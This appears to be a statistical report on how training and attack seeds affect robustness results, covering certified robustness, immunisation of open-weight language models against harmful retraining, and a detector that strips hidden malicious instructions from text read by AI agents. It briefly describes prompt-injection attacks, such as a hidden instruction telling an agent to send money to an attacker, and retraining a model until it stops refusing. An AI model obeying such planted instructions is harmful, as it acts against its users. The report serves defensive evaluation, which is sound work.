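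### Ten verified networks on each dataset

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied how certified robustness, rather than accuracy, varies across seeds. They trained ten small image networks to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the training seed differed.

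Le and Cao used a program called α,β-CROWN to try to prove, for each network, that an image's label would stay the same if no pixel changed by more than ε, the perturbation size. They used the first 100 test images from each dataset and allowed five minutes per proof. Certified robustness was the number of successful proofs. Unlike RanMASK's certificate, these proofs involve no random sampling, but a network that is robust on an image receives no certificate if the program runs out of time. Some of the spread could therefore reflect how hard the networks were to verify.

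Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars. The networks were similarly accurate partly because Le and Cao stopped each training run once test accuracy reached a threshold, 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars. Some networks may have trained longer than others, which could itself have affected their robustness.

The first four numerical columns of the table come from the paper, except for the binomial standard error. The last column is explained below. Means are in per cent and spreads are in percentage points.

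| Images and ε | Mean certified | Standard deviation | Binomial standard error | Correlation between halves | Shared standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.989 | 22.2 |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.986 | 28.8 |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.966 | 20.3 |
| Mars, 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.834 | 5.7 |
| Mars, 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.416 | 3.8 |
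| Mars, 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.311 | 4.1 |
| Mars, 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.455 | 5.0 |
| Mars, 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.576 | 5.1 |
| Mars, 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.733 | 10.9 |

The MNIST spreads are about five to six times the binomial standard error, so many images must have gained or lost their certificates together. Five of the six Mars spreads are only 1.0 to 1.4 times that error, so it is hard to tell from those five alone how much the Mars networks really differed in robustness.

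### What the two halves reveal

Le and Cao applied Jordan's split-half check, comparing the first 50 images with the other 50. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so a network with many certificates in one half almost always had many in the other. On Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311.

The paper's review of earlier research and its results section give different figures. The review lists correlations of 96.3% for MNIST and 45.5% for Mars, and a standard deviation of 28.8 points. In the results section, 45.5% is the Mars correlation at one of the six perturbation sizes, 96.3% does not appear, and the standard deviation is 28.9 points. The table above uses the figures from the results section.

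The correlation also makes it possible to estimate how much of the spread reflects differences that both halves share. Let r be the correlation and v the variance of the score on one half, assumed equal for both. The shared part has variance r·v. The full score is the average of the two halves, so its variance is v(1 + r)/2. Dividing one by the other gives

shared fraction of the variance = 2r / (1 + r)

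On MNIST, this fraction is at least 98%. On Mars, it is 47% at the lowest correlation and 91% at the highest (own calculation). The last column of the table gives the corresponding standard deviations. The estimates for Mars suggest real differences between networks of about 4 to 6 points for most perturbation sizes, in addition to noise from the small image sample.

Ten networks are too few to measure a weak correlation well. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.311 is about −0.40 to 0.79, so the data are consistent with either no shared variation or a great deal of it. For the lowest MNIST value, the interval is 0.86 to 0.99 (own calculation). The contrast between the datasets is real at ε = 0.0006 on Mars, but the strength of the Mars correlation is very uncertain.

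Le and Cao present the wide spread and the weak correlation as two separate reasons for concern, but the two mostly occur on different datasets. On MNIST, where the spread is extreme, a network that does well on some images also does well on others, so choosing the best seed produces a more robust network. On Mars, choosing a seed is unreliable because much of the difference between networks may be due to chance in a sample of 50 images. More test images would reduce that part of the Mars spread but hardly affect the spread on MNIST.

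### The comparison with eleven published gains

Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers that propose ways to improve certified robustness. Each paper's largest gain was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and Le and Cao report that none of the papers gave a confidence interval. They call such results "likely unconvincing" because the largest standard deviation on each of their own datasets exceeds all eleven gains.

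The Mars part of this argument depends on one perturbation size. In a chi-square test, which compares a measured variance with a fixed value, the 11.8-point standard deviation was significantly larger than 8.5 points, the second-largest gain (p = 0.046), but not significantly larger than 9.85 points. However, 11.8 is the highest of six Mars values, and picking the highest makes a significant result more likely. The other five are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, below five of the eleven gains.

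Comparing a gain with one standard deviation is too lenient for single runs and too strict for well-repeated experiments, because the standard deviation describes the spread of single runs, while the uncertainty of a gain depends on how many runs each method has. If each method has one run and a standard deviation of 11.8 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 16.7 points, so a gain of 9.85 points could easily be due to chance. With 25 runs of each, the standard error is 3.3 points and the same gain is clear evidence of an improvement (own calculation).

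The 28.9-point spread on MNIST is real, but it exaggerates how different the networks are, because the perturbation sizes lie where average certified robustness falls most steeply. It drops by 59 points between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008. If the networks had identical curves shifted sideways, differences of about 0.001 in the perturbation they withstand, or about one seventh of the perturbation size, would produce the whole spread (own calculation). The same networks would look almost equally robust at a much smaller ε, where nearly every image would receive a certificate, or at a much larger one, where almost none would.

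The most serious difficulty is that the surveyed papers used different training methods from Le and Cao's. Le and Cao trained their networks only to label images correctly. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), one of the surveyed papers, trained networks specifically to be provably robust. Its best MNIST network had certificates for 97.8% of test images at ε = 0.1, a perturbation about 14 times as large as the one at which Le and Cao's networks averaged 54.3%. The spread in robustness among ordinary networks near their breaking point is weak evidence about the spread among networks trained to withstand much larger changes.

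That paper also contains evidence that its gains are not just luck. It compares its method, CROWN-IBP, with an older one called IBP, which it found sensitive to the starting weights. In 63 comparisons using 45 pairs of trained networks, CROWN-IBP has the lower share of uncertified images in 60, IBP has the lower share in two, and one is a tie (own calculation). A lead in nearly every comparison is very unlikely to be chance, though a single gain of a few points might be. An appendix also describes five repeat runs with very small standard deviations, although Le and Cao list the paper as giving no interval.

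Le and Cao are still right that a paper reporting one run leaves this question open. Their experiment shows that certified robustness can vary enormously when accuracy does not. It cannot provide a margin of error that applies to other methods, so researchers have to measure the spread of each method separately.

### Why accuracy and robustness can behave differently

Jordan's result depends on errors being nearly independent from one image to the next. Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each input falls. A new seed moves some borderline inputs to the correct side and others to the wrong side, and most of these changes cancel out. Robustness also depends on how far each input is from the boundary. If a seed places the boundary slightly closer to most inputs, accuracy may not change, but many inputs lose their robustness at the same time.

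Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it rewards correct labels on unaltered inputs. Le and Cao's MNIST networks fit this explanation, and so do the three BERT models trained with FreeLB in the RSMI experiments. Those three models had nearly equal clean accuracy but very different robust accuracy.

An attack also creates test data unlike the training data, and Jordan found real differences between runs on such data. Unlike a fixed set of unusual inputs such as HANS, TextFooler searches for wording that exploits each model's weaknesses, so the attacked texts differ between models.

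A spread in robust accuracy may not reflect real differences between models. Independent noise could explain RSMI's small spread on RoBERTa, and the Mars results include both real differences and noise. The split-half check can help to separate the two for text defences as well, and it requires no further attacks if the evaluator has saved the outcome for each text. However, it requires enough trained models, because the correlation between the halves must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level with ten models, 0.88 with five, and 0.997 with three (own calculation).

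## Recent text-safety papers that repeated their experiments with three to five seeds

Few teams can train 100 models for each method they compare. In *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), Steven Bethard examined how seeds were used in 85 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. More than half used them in ways he considered risky, such as fixing a single seed so that others could replicate the result, or comparing methods by their scores over several seeds. Bethard regards the seed as a setting that developers can tune, like the learning rate. An average over seeds is still the right measure of what a team should expect from training a method once.

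In *Assessing Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found that both average scores and predictions for single texts varied substantially between seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. Three text-safety papers from 2026 repeated some of their own experiments, with three, four and five seeds.

### RepNoise and BECON under a retraining attack

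*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to protect language models whose weights are public. Anyone can retrain such a model on harmful questions and answers until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Immunisation changes the weights before release to slow this retraining. RepNoise (2024) is designed to turn the model's internal representations of harmful text into noise. BECON, the new method, makes the model's error on harmful examples nearly flat around the released weights, so the attacker's training has little slope to follow. It also makes the curvature of the error very uneven between directions, which can slow training further.

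Nguyen and colleagues immunised the language model Llama-2-7B, retrained it on harmful examples only, and then asked it 699 malicious questions. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a separate classifier flagged as harmful.

The main comparison used one seed. RepNoise had the lower harmful score after 20 passes through the harmful data, and also with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Nguyen and colleagues then ran both methods in these two settings with two more seeds. The table shows their results in per cent, along with binomial standard errors calculated for this report.

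| Attack and method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean ± standard deviation | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes, RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 ± 14.84 | 1.8 |
| 20 passes, BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 ± 1.66 | 1.6 |
| Higher learning rate, RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 ± 20.06 | 1.8 |
| Higher learning rate, BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 ± 0.79 | 1.8 |

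In both settings, RepNoise had the lower (better) score with the first seed, and BECON did with the other two. But if the methods were equally good, BECON would still do better with at least two of three seeds half the time.

Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, leads to the same conclusion. After 20 passes, RepNoise's mean is 6.8 points higher than BECON's, with a standard error of 8.6 points. This gives a t of 0.79, and significance at the 5% level would require about 4.2. The 95% interval ranges from BECON being 30 points worse to 43 points better. With the higher learning rate, RepNoise's mean is 0.7 points lower, t is 0.06, and the interval extends about 50 points either way (own calculation). With the two extra seeds, the original ranking no longer holds, but the opposite ranking isn't established either. Nguyen and colleagues call the methods "comparable"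 at the higher learning rate, but they present BECON's lower mean after 20 passes without a test.

The three seeds do support the claim that RepNoise is less stable than BECON. Its variance is about 80 times BECON's in the first setting and 650 times in the second, well above the factor of 39 that the F-test requires with three runs each. RepNoise's standard deviations are 8 and 11 times the binomial standard error, so many answers must have changed together between seeds, whereas independent changes in single answers could explain all of BECON's spread (own calculation).

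The two settings may not be independent tests. RepNoise's first seed gave its lowest score in both, and BECON's first seed gave its highest. This pattern would make sense if Nguyen and colleagues attacked the same three immunised models in both settings.

### Which results they repeated

Nguyen and colleagues say the two settings they repeated were the ones in which RepNoise outperformed BECON, but their tables contain two more such settings. RepNoise scored 43.35% and BECON 50.21% after 50 passes, and the scores were 52.36% and 54.79% with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ (lower is better). Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons, or any that BECON won, such as the one after five passes, where BECON scored 1.00% and RepNoise 13.02%. Repeating only unfavourable results tilts the overall comparison towards the new method, because it can correct an unlucky loss but leaves a lucky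 win in place.

Even with the first seed alone, RepNoise's harmful score did not rise steadily with the learning rate. It fell from 13.02% to 9.63% when the learning rate rose from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, then jumped to 54.51% at 1 × 10⁻⁴. RepNoise may fail abruptly at an attack strength that depends on the seed. If so, scores would vary most near that strength, much as certified robustness did in Le and Cao's MNIST networks. A standard deviation of 15 or 20 points may therefore not apply to much weaker or stronger attacks, and BECON's 12-point lead after five passes could be real.

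The paper also does not specify whether each new seed repeated the immunisation, the attack or both. The answer could change which method is preferable. If the variation comes from immunisation, a developer can immunise three models, attack each one and release the most resistant. This would favour RepNoise, whose best score after 20 passes was 15.74%, compared with 24.57% for BECON. If the variation comes from the attack, an attacker can try three seeds and keep the most harmful model. This would favour BECON, whose worst score was 27.47%, compared with 44.35% for RepNoise.

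### Small and large gaps between three-seed averages

In the paper, Nguyen and colleagues also test the case where a company lets customers retrain a model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. They average these results over three seeds but usually don't report the spread.

Two tables in Nguyen and colleagues' paper appear to list the same configuration, in which BECON uses only its flattening term and the customer's data are mainly school mathematics problems. BECON's harmful score is 10.40% in one table and 8.92% in the other. Nguyen and colleagues interpret 8.92% as a slight improvement on a rival method, Booster, which scores 9.06%, but 10.40% would be worse than Booster. If both BECON values are averages of three runs, repeating the experiment changed the average by 1.5 percentage points, about ten times the claimed improvement (own calculation).

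Three seeds are enough to detect some larger effects. In another experiment, on the language model Qwen2-7B, BECON's curvature term alone reduced the harmful score on the mathematics data from 14.54% with ordinary safety training to 3.62% (standard deviation 1.47 points). Nguyen and colleagues don't give the spread of the 14.54%. If it is also an average of three runs, the standard deviation of those runs would have to exceed about 5 points to make the reduction inconclusive (own calculation). On two other datasets, the reductions were more than 23 points.

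### A malicious-instruction detector with four training seeds

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* introduced CAD, a detector for AI agents that read emails, web pages and other outside text. An attacker can hide an instruction in such text, for example to send money to the attacker's account. Before the agent reads the text, CAD checks each sentence and deletes those it classifies as malicious.

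CAD converts each sentence into a list of numbers. It also calculates how much removing the sentence changes the representation of the user's request and the whole document. A small neural network uses both results to classify the sentence. CAD trains only this network, so the training seed does not affect the larger model that produces the numbers.

With four training seeds, the 95% interval extends 1.6 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which is narrow enough for only some comparisons. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, adaptive attacks that revise the hidden instruction against each defence succeeded 8.0% of the time against CAD and 26.7% against PIGuard, both detectors. They succeeded 6.1% of the time against DRIFT, which restricts what the agent can do. If 8.0% were the mean of four training runs, the interval would exclude PIGuard's score unless the standard deviation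 was more than 11.8 points, but would exclude DRIFT's score only if the standard deviation was below 1.2 points (own calculation). Four seeds could therefore support a claim that CAD outperforms PIGuard, but probably could not distinguish CAD from DRIFT. The paper claims only that CAD's attack success rate is competitive with the best alternatives.

Such an interval covers the variation from training CAD, but not the choice of benchmark tasks. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, the task-completion rates without an attack all match whole numbers out of 60: 28 tasks with no defence, 22 with CAD and 11 with DRIFT. The binomial standard error of CAD's 36.7% is 6.2 points. If the scores came from separate sets of tasks, CAD's 10-point loss compared with no defence would be 1.1 standard errors of the difference, and its 18-point lead over DRIFT would be 2.3 (own calculation). More training seeds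 would do little to reduce this uncertainty, but comparing the defences task by task would help, since they all faced the same tasks.

The paper also trains versions of CAD with different shares of simulated attacks, then draws curves through the versions with the best trade-offs between usefulness and security. As with best-of-three scores, this selection favours lucky results. If five versions were equally good and each score had an independent error of 6.2 points, the best score would be about 7 points above the average (own calculation). The real effect is probably smaller, because the versions share tasks.

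### An AI-text detector with five seeds

The five training runs of *DeBERTa-ConPara*, which gave a balanced accuracy of 92.20 ± 0.75%, used an earlier version of the detector. Its developers trained the version used for the paper's main results only once. That version uses a larger pretrained model and more training data, so the earlier spread may not apply to it.

The spread across seeds also depends on the measure. In one configuration, detection rates differed by up to 10.68 points across three seeds, according to the paper's limitations section. This rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of human texts. The threshold depends on the few human texts that look most machine-written, so a small shift in their scores can change the detection rate a lot. A range of 10.68 points over three runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about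 6.3 points (own calculation).

Even at a less strict threshold, which wrongly flags 5% of human texts, some reported gains are smaller than the difference between seeds. The paper credits additional training data with raising the detection rate from 97.65% to 97.79%, but a second seed of the earlier version scored 97.29%, 0.36 points below the first.

The paper's largest experiment tests whether 30 handcrafted measurements of the text, such as sentence length and repetition, improve the detector. At the 1% threshold, adding them lowered the detection rate in all four conditions, by 0.14 to 7.07 points, and the paper relies on this consistency. However, the four conditions involve only two pairs of trained models, each tested with and without a step that removes disguised and invisible characters. If the measurements had no effect, both pairs would still differ in the same direction half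 the time (own calculation).

The models in each pair also share a training seed, which should reduce the variation between them, according to the paper. The reduction may be small, because a tiny change to one weight made Jordan's long training runs diverge almost as much as a new seed did.

The evidence for the character-cleaning step itself is better. The step raised the detection rate by up to 15 points, and each comparison used the same trained model with and without it, so differences between training runs cannot explain the gain. The size of the gain could still vary in other trained models.

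### Repeating only the new method

A team that trains its own method several times may still take a rival's score from a single run. If the team runs its method n times, and single runs of the two methods have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then

variance of the measured gap = σ₁²/n + σ₂²

More runs of the new method shrink only the first term. The second stays the same, and one baseline run isn't enough to estimate it. Assuming both methods have the same spread is risky, since RepNoise's standard deviation after 20 passes was nine times BECON's.

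The RepNoise results show that treating a single run as exact can reverse the outcome of a comparison. If Nguyen and colleagues had repeated only BECON after 20 passes, they would have compared its mean of 25.55% (standard error 0.96 points) with a single RepNoise score. With RepNoise's first seed, which scored 15.74%, t would be 10.2 and RepNoise would appear clearly better (p = 0.009). With its second seed, which scored 44.35%, t would be 19.6 and BECON would appear clearly better (own calculation).

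The comparison between BECON and Booster remains uncertain because Booster has only one score. After 20 passes, that score is 24.32%, which is 3.15 points lower than BECON's first score but only 1.2 points lower than BECON's three-seed mean. More runs of Booster are also needed to show which method is better on average.

A single trained baseline can be enough if the claim concerns that particular model. DeBERTa-ConPara's baselines include released detectors that users can download as tested. DeBERTa-ConPara has an average balanced accuracy of 93.1% on three external test sets, compared with 85.9% for the released version of MELD, the best of these detectors. Retraining DeBERTa-ConPara would show whether its lead over that version of MELD is typical. To claim that its training method is better, its developers would also have to retrain MELD, preferably on the same data, because DeBERTa-ConPara's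 training data came from the same collections as the test sets.

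## How to measure each source of fluctuation

The three scores for RepNoise and the three for RSMI can't show how much of the spread came from the models and how much from the attacks. Attacking each trained model more than once separates the two effects.

### Training R models and attacking each K times

The experimenter trains R models with different training seeds and attacks each one K times on the same texts, using new inference and attack seeds every time. For each text in each of the R × K runs, the experimenter saves the model's label before and after the attack, along with the text's final wording.

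A simple model splits each score into three parts. For attack k on trained model r,

zᵣₖ = μ + Tᵣ + Iᵣₖ

where μ is the mean over all possible models and attacks. Tᵣ is the effect of the trained model, with standard deviation σ_T across models. Iᵣₖ is the effect of the repeat, with standard deviation σ_I across attacks on one model.

The spread within each model gives σ_I. If z̄ᵣ is the mean score of model r and z̄ is the overall mean, then

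within-model variance v_W = Σ (zᵣₖ − z̄ᵣ)² / [R(K − 1)], which estimates σ_I²

between-model variance v_B = Σ (z̄ᵣ − z̄)² / (R − 1), which estimates σ_T² + σ_I²/K

The second expression contains σ_I²/K because averaging K attacks does not remove all of their noise. Subtracting it leaves

σ_T² ≈ v_B − v_W/K

The table shows invented robust accuracies for four models, each attacked three times.

| Trained model | First attack | Second attack | Third attack | Mean |
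|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.0 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| B | 59.4 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.0 |
| C | 60.5 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 61.0 |
| D | 60.6 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 62.0 |

Here v_W is 1.10 and v_B is 4.67, so σ_I is about 1.0 point and σ_T is about 2.1 points. If v_B had been smaller than v_W/K, the estimate of σ_T² would have been negative. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but a negative estimate means only that the experiment could not detect a difference between the models.

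With K = 1, there is no within-model spread to measure, so the two variances cannot be separated. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks graded by language models, uses three repeats for this reason.

### The standard error of the mean

The overall mean averages R model effects and R × K repeat effects, so

variance of the mean = σ_T²/R + σ_I²/(RK)

This equals the expected value of v_B/R, so the R model means are enough to compute the standard error. In the example, the standard error is √(4.67/4) = 1.08 points. With four models, t is 3.18, and the 95% interval extends 3.4 points on either side of the mean.

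Treating the twelve scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.62 and an interval of only ±1.4 points (own calculation). Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication. In his example, one run of a network simulation records the delays of a million packets but provides only one independent observation of the network. He usually recommends reducing each independent run to one number before calculating any statistics. For a robustness comparison, that number is each trained model's mean score.

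Suppose σ_T is 2 points and σ_I is 1 point. The formula then gives these standard errors.

| Trained models | Attacks on each | Total attacks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.93 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |

Tripling the number of attacks reduces the variance much less than doubling the number of models. Repeating attacks can reduce it by a factor of at most 1 + σ_I²/σ_T², which is 1.25 here.

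In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the corresponding limit for language models that write code, with coding problems in place of trained models. They ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 problems. The median limit was 1.34, so unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical confidence interval by only 14%. About 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs, which left little noise for repeats to average out.

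### Using the outcomes of single texts

Estimating σ_I from a few overall scores wastes information. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. It estimates prediction noise for each question and averages the results. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, this estimator had about 1/500 the variance of an estimate based on the five overall scores.

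The same method works for attacks on a stochastic classifier. If text i survives a share p̂ᵢ of K attacks on one trained model, then

σ_I² ≈ (1/N²) · Σ [K/(K − 1)] · p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)

With two attacks, only texts that survive one and fail the other contribute, and each of them adds ½ to the sum. If D texts change outcome,

σ_I ≈ √(D/2) / N

If 80 of 1,000 texts change outcome between two attacks on the same model, σ_I is about 0.63 points, with an uncertainty of about 6% of that value. The two overall scores alone would provide almost no information about their spread (own calculation).

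This shortcut requires outcomes on different texts to be independent. They may not be if one inference seed applies the same noise pattern to every text in a run. A v_W much larger than the shortcut's estimate suggests that texts changed outcome together. As Wang points out, the shortcut also fails for training seeds, because one new model can change the outcome on many texts at once. Only training more models can improve the estimate of σ_T.

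The estimated standard deviation of the model means becomes more precise only slowly as models are added. With five models, its 95% interval extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value, if the means are normally distributed (own calculation).

### Choices that stay the same in every run

The estimate of σ_T covers only what the experimenter changes between models. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured several other sources of variation on five tasks, two of which used BERT. It changed one source at a time, with 200 seeds for each source within training. Resampling the data had the largest effect. Changing the starting weights usually produced less than half as much variance. Changing the order of the training examples had about the same effect as changing the starting weights, as did repeating the search for hyperparameters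 (settings such as the learning rate).

Choices that every run shares make the scores correlated. If k runs each have variance V and an average correlation of ρ,

variance of their mean = V/k + [(k − 1)/k] · ρV

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρV. For repeated attacks on a single trained model, V is σ_T² + σ_I² and ρ is σ_T²/V, so the formula becomes σ_T² + σ_I²/K. With the example's values, the standard error of the method's average score would still be 2.0 points after a hundred attacks on one model.

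The same limit applies to models that share one hyperparameter search. Bouthillier and colleagues compared up to 100 such runs with runs that each had their own search. When they changed only the starting weights, the shared-search runs were no more precise than two fully independent runs on any task. When they changed everything except the hyperparameters, the precision matched that of 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. Doing 100 runs this way took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own search.

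An experimenter who has to retrain anyway can change the starting weights, data order and other random choices together without extra computation. Resampling the training texts as well makes the result apply to the method more generally, rather than only to one training set.

### How many attacks to run on each model

The best K depends on the cost of training a model, c_T, and of attacking it once, c_A. A budget B pays for R = B/(c_T + K·c_A) models. Substituting this into the variance of the mean gives

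variance = (σ_T² + σ_I²/K) · (c_T + K·c_A) / B

When the brackets are multiplied out, two of the four terms depend on K:

K·σ_T²·c_A + σ_I²·c_T/K

The first term grows with K because extra attacks use money that could have paid for more models. The second shrinks because the attacks average out noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

K* = (σ_I/σ_T) · √(c_T/c_A)

Zhou and colleagues derived the same formula for the number of runs per coding problem. K must be a whole number, and going from K to K + 1 attacks is worthwhile only if K*² is greater than K(K + 1). The table shows how much larger the standard error is than with the best K at the same budget, if σ_T is 2 points and σ_I is 1 point (own calculation).

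| Attacks on each model | Training costs as much as one attack | Training costs as much as 16 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | best | 2% larger |
| 2 | 16% larger | best |
| 3 | 32% larger | 1% larger |
| 5 | 59% larger | 4% larger |

The number of attacks per model hardly matters when training takes most of the compute. Extra repeats waste much of the compute when attacks take most of it, as they often do for text defences. TextFooler needed 1,917 queries per film review against RSMI on RoBERTa, and each query requires at least five predictions, so an attack on 1,000 reviews takes about 9.6 million predictions. Ten passes through IMDb's 25,000 training reviews would take about as much compute as 750,000 predictions, if a training step takes three times as much as a prediction. Attacking would then take about 13 times as much compute as training, and a second attack on each model would be worthwhile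 only if σ_I were more than five times σ_T (own calculation).

A second attack on some models is still useful, because it is the only way to estimate σ_I. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs for this purpose. For a text defence, the experimenter could attack two or three models twice, count the texts whose outcome differs between the two attacks, and use the rest of the budget to attack new models once each.

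Deterministic baselines under TextFooler need no repeats, except to check for rounding differences on the hardware. Their whole budget can go towards retraining, so a stochastic defence and its baseline don't need the same K.

Raising the vote count also makes scores steadier, but it changes the classifier being measured. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a similar warning about temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question is always right or always wrong. This removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions to 1/4. Wang observed this shift on a coding benchmark, where prediction noise was larger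 at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while their total stayed about the same. Voting over many masked copies also pushes each text towards always right or always wrong.

### Defences that wrap a fixed classifier

AdvFooler and MaskPure both use an existing classifier without retraining it. An experimenter can therefore repeat the attack K times on one classifier and report a standard error of σ_I/√K, which is the right error for a claim about that classifier on those texts. For models supplied by someone else, Bouthillier and colleagues consider the test data the only remaining source of variation, but a stochastic defence adds its own random draws.

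Showing that the defence makes classifiers more robust in general requires testing it on several underlying classifiers. Plain BERT's robust accuracy under TextFooler varied widely between papers, and a wrapper may help a fragile classifier more than a robust one. The experimenter can train R plain classifiers once and apply every wrapper to each of them, so that all the defences share the same training runs. MaskPure's refilling model needs extra training, which must also be repeated.

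This design allows a comparison within each classifier. If classifier r has robust accuracy Wᵣ with the wrapper and Uᵣ without it, its gain is Wᵣ − Uᵣ. The standard error of the average gain over R classifiers is the standard deviation of their gains divided by √R. Differences between classifiers that affect both scores equally cancel out.

Sellam and colleagues showed the benefit of pairing in a gender-bias experiment that compared each pretrained copy of BERT before and after extra training on swapped pronouns. Bias scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so the ranges overlapped. But most copies improved, and the average reduction of 0.162 had a p-value of 0.001, even allowing for the small set of 60 occupations in the test.

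### Saved attacks and new attacks

An evaluator can repeat a measurement either by saving the final altered texts from one attack and resubmitting them with new inference seeds, or by running the whole attack again.

Resubmitting saved texts measures how consistently the classifier labels those wordings. It is the right way to estimate survival over repeated tries, and it takes few queries. One new TextFooler attack on RSMI uses as many queries as 1,917 rounds of resubmission.

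Robust accuracy is the result of the whole search, so its σ_I has to be measured by rerunning the attack, which also captures the variation in the search. Resubmitting the same adversarial texts usually leaves out part of the variation, and the resulting scores can have a different mean.

Mean accuracy can be very different when measured on new attacks than on saved attack texts. Suppose the classifier labels every altered version of a text correctly with probability 0.9, and the attack tries up to 20 versions before giving up. The attack finds at least one wrong answer 88% of the time, so average robust accuracy over new attacks is 12%. If the evaluator instead saves the version that produced the wrong answer and resubmits it, the classifier is right 90% of the time (own calculation). The resubmission test by Moon and colleagues had a similar result for RSMI.

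Both scores are correct, but they describe different attackers. The 12% applies to an attacker who benefits from any wrong answer during the search, and the 90% to one who has to submit the finished text once more. To calculate the second score for a whole test set, the evaluator also has to save and resubmit the final text from each failed attack, because the classifier sometimes mislabels it.

Texts saved from an attack on one model are also a poor test of another, because a newly trained model may resist those texts and still be just as easy to attack directly. Estimating σ_T for an attacker who can query each model therefore requires a new attack on each model.

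An experimenter can combine both kinds of repeat by resubmitting the final texts from each attack M times. If σ_A is the standard deviation caused by the search and σ_P the one caused by a single resubmission, then

variance of the mean = σ_T²/R + σ_A²/(RK) + σ_P²/(RKM)

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses this approach to plan language-model evaluations. It estimates the variance from each source, then divides each variance by the number of values a proposed design would average over. In this formula, M is easy to increase, but resubmissions reduce only the last term.

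### Comparing two methods on the same texts

Testing both methods on the same texts reduces the noise from text sampling, because some texts are easy for almost every classifier. Miller expresses the benefit as

paired variance = unpaired variance − 2·Cov(x_A, x_B)/N

where x_A and x_B are the two methods' expected scores on a text and Cov is their covariance. If both have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, with no prediction noise, the formula halves the variance. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, which appears to be an arithmetic slip (own calculation).

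For two particular trained models, the comparison depends only on the texts where they differ. Let b be the number of texts that survive only with method A, and c the number that survive only with method B. Then

gap = (b − c)/N

standard error = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/N ] / N

Suppose robust accuracy is 80% for A and 78% for B on the same 1,000 texts, with only A correct on b = 60 texts and only B correct on c = 40. The paired standard error is 1.0 point, compared with 1.8 points for separate samples (own calculation). Pairing therefore makes the 2-point gap equal to 2.0 standard errors instead of 1.1. This calculation omits the variation from retraining, so it can show only that one trained copy of A is more robust than one trained copy of B.

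Tests that account only for variation among texts can find real differences between models trained with the same method. Wang compared pairs of language models that differed only in training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, such a test found significant differences in more pairs than chance would explain. It found fewer on another benchmark.

Some test texts are also related, such as several reviews of one film. Miller shows that treating related questions as independent can make the standard error too small. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. An evaluator can account for this by resampling whole groups of related texts rather than individual texts.

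### When matched seeds help

Giving both methods the same training seed is useful only if the seed produces something they share. Two defences have a lot in common if they are built on the same trained classifier or start from the same pretrained copy. If their training code uses random numbers differently, the same seed may have no common effect. Jordan found that long training runs can diverge after a tiny change, so even an identical data order may not keep the scores correlated.

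Matching inference seeds has a similar limit. Two versions of RanMASK can apply the same masks to the original text, but their outputs soon lead TextFooler to try different substitute words. The same seed may then no longer affect both versions comparably.

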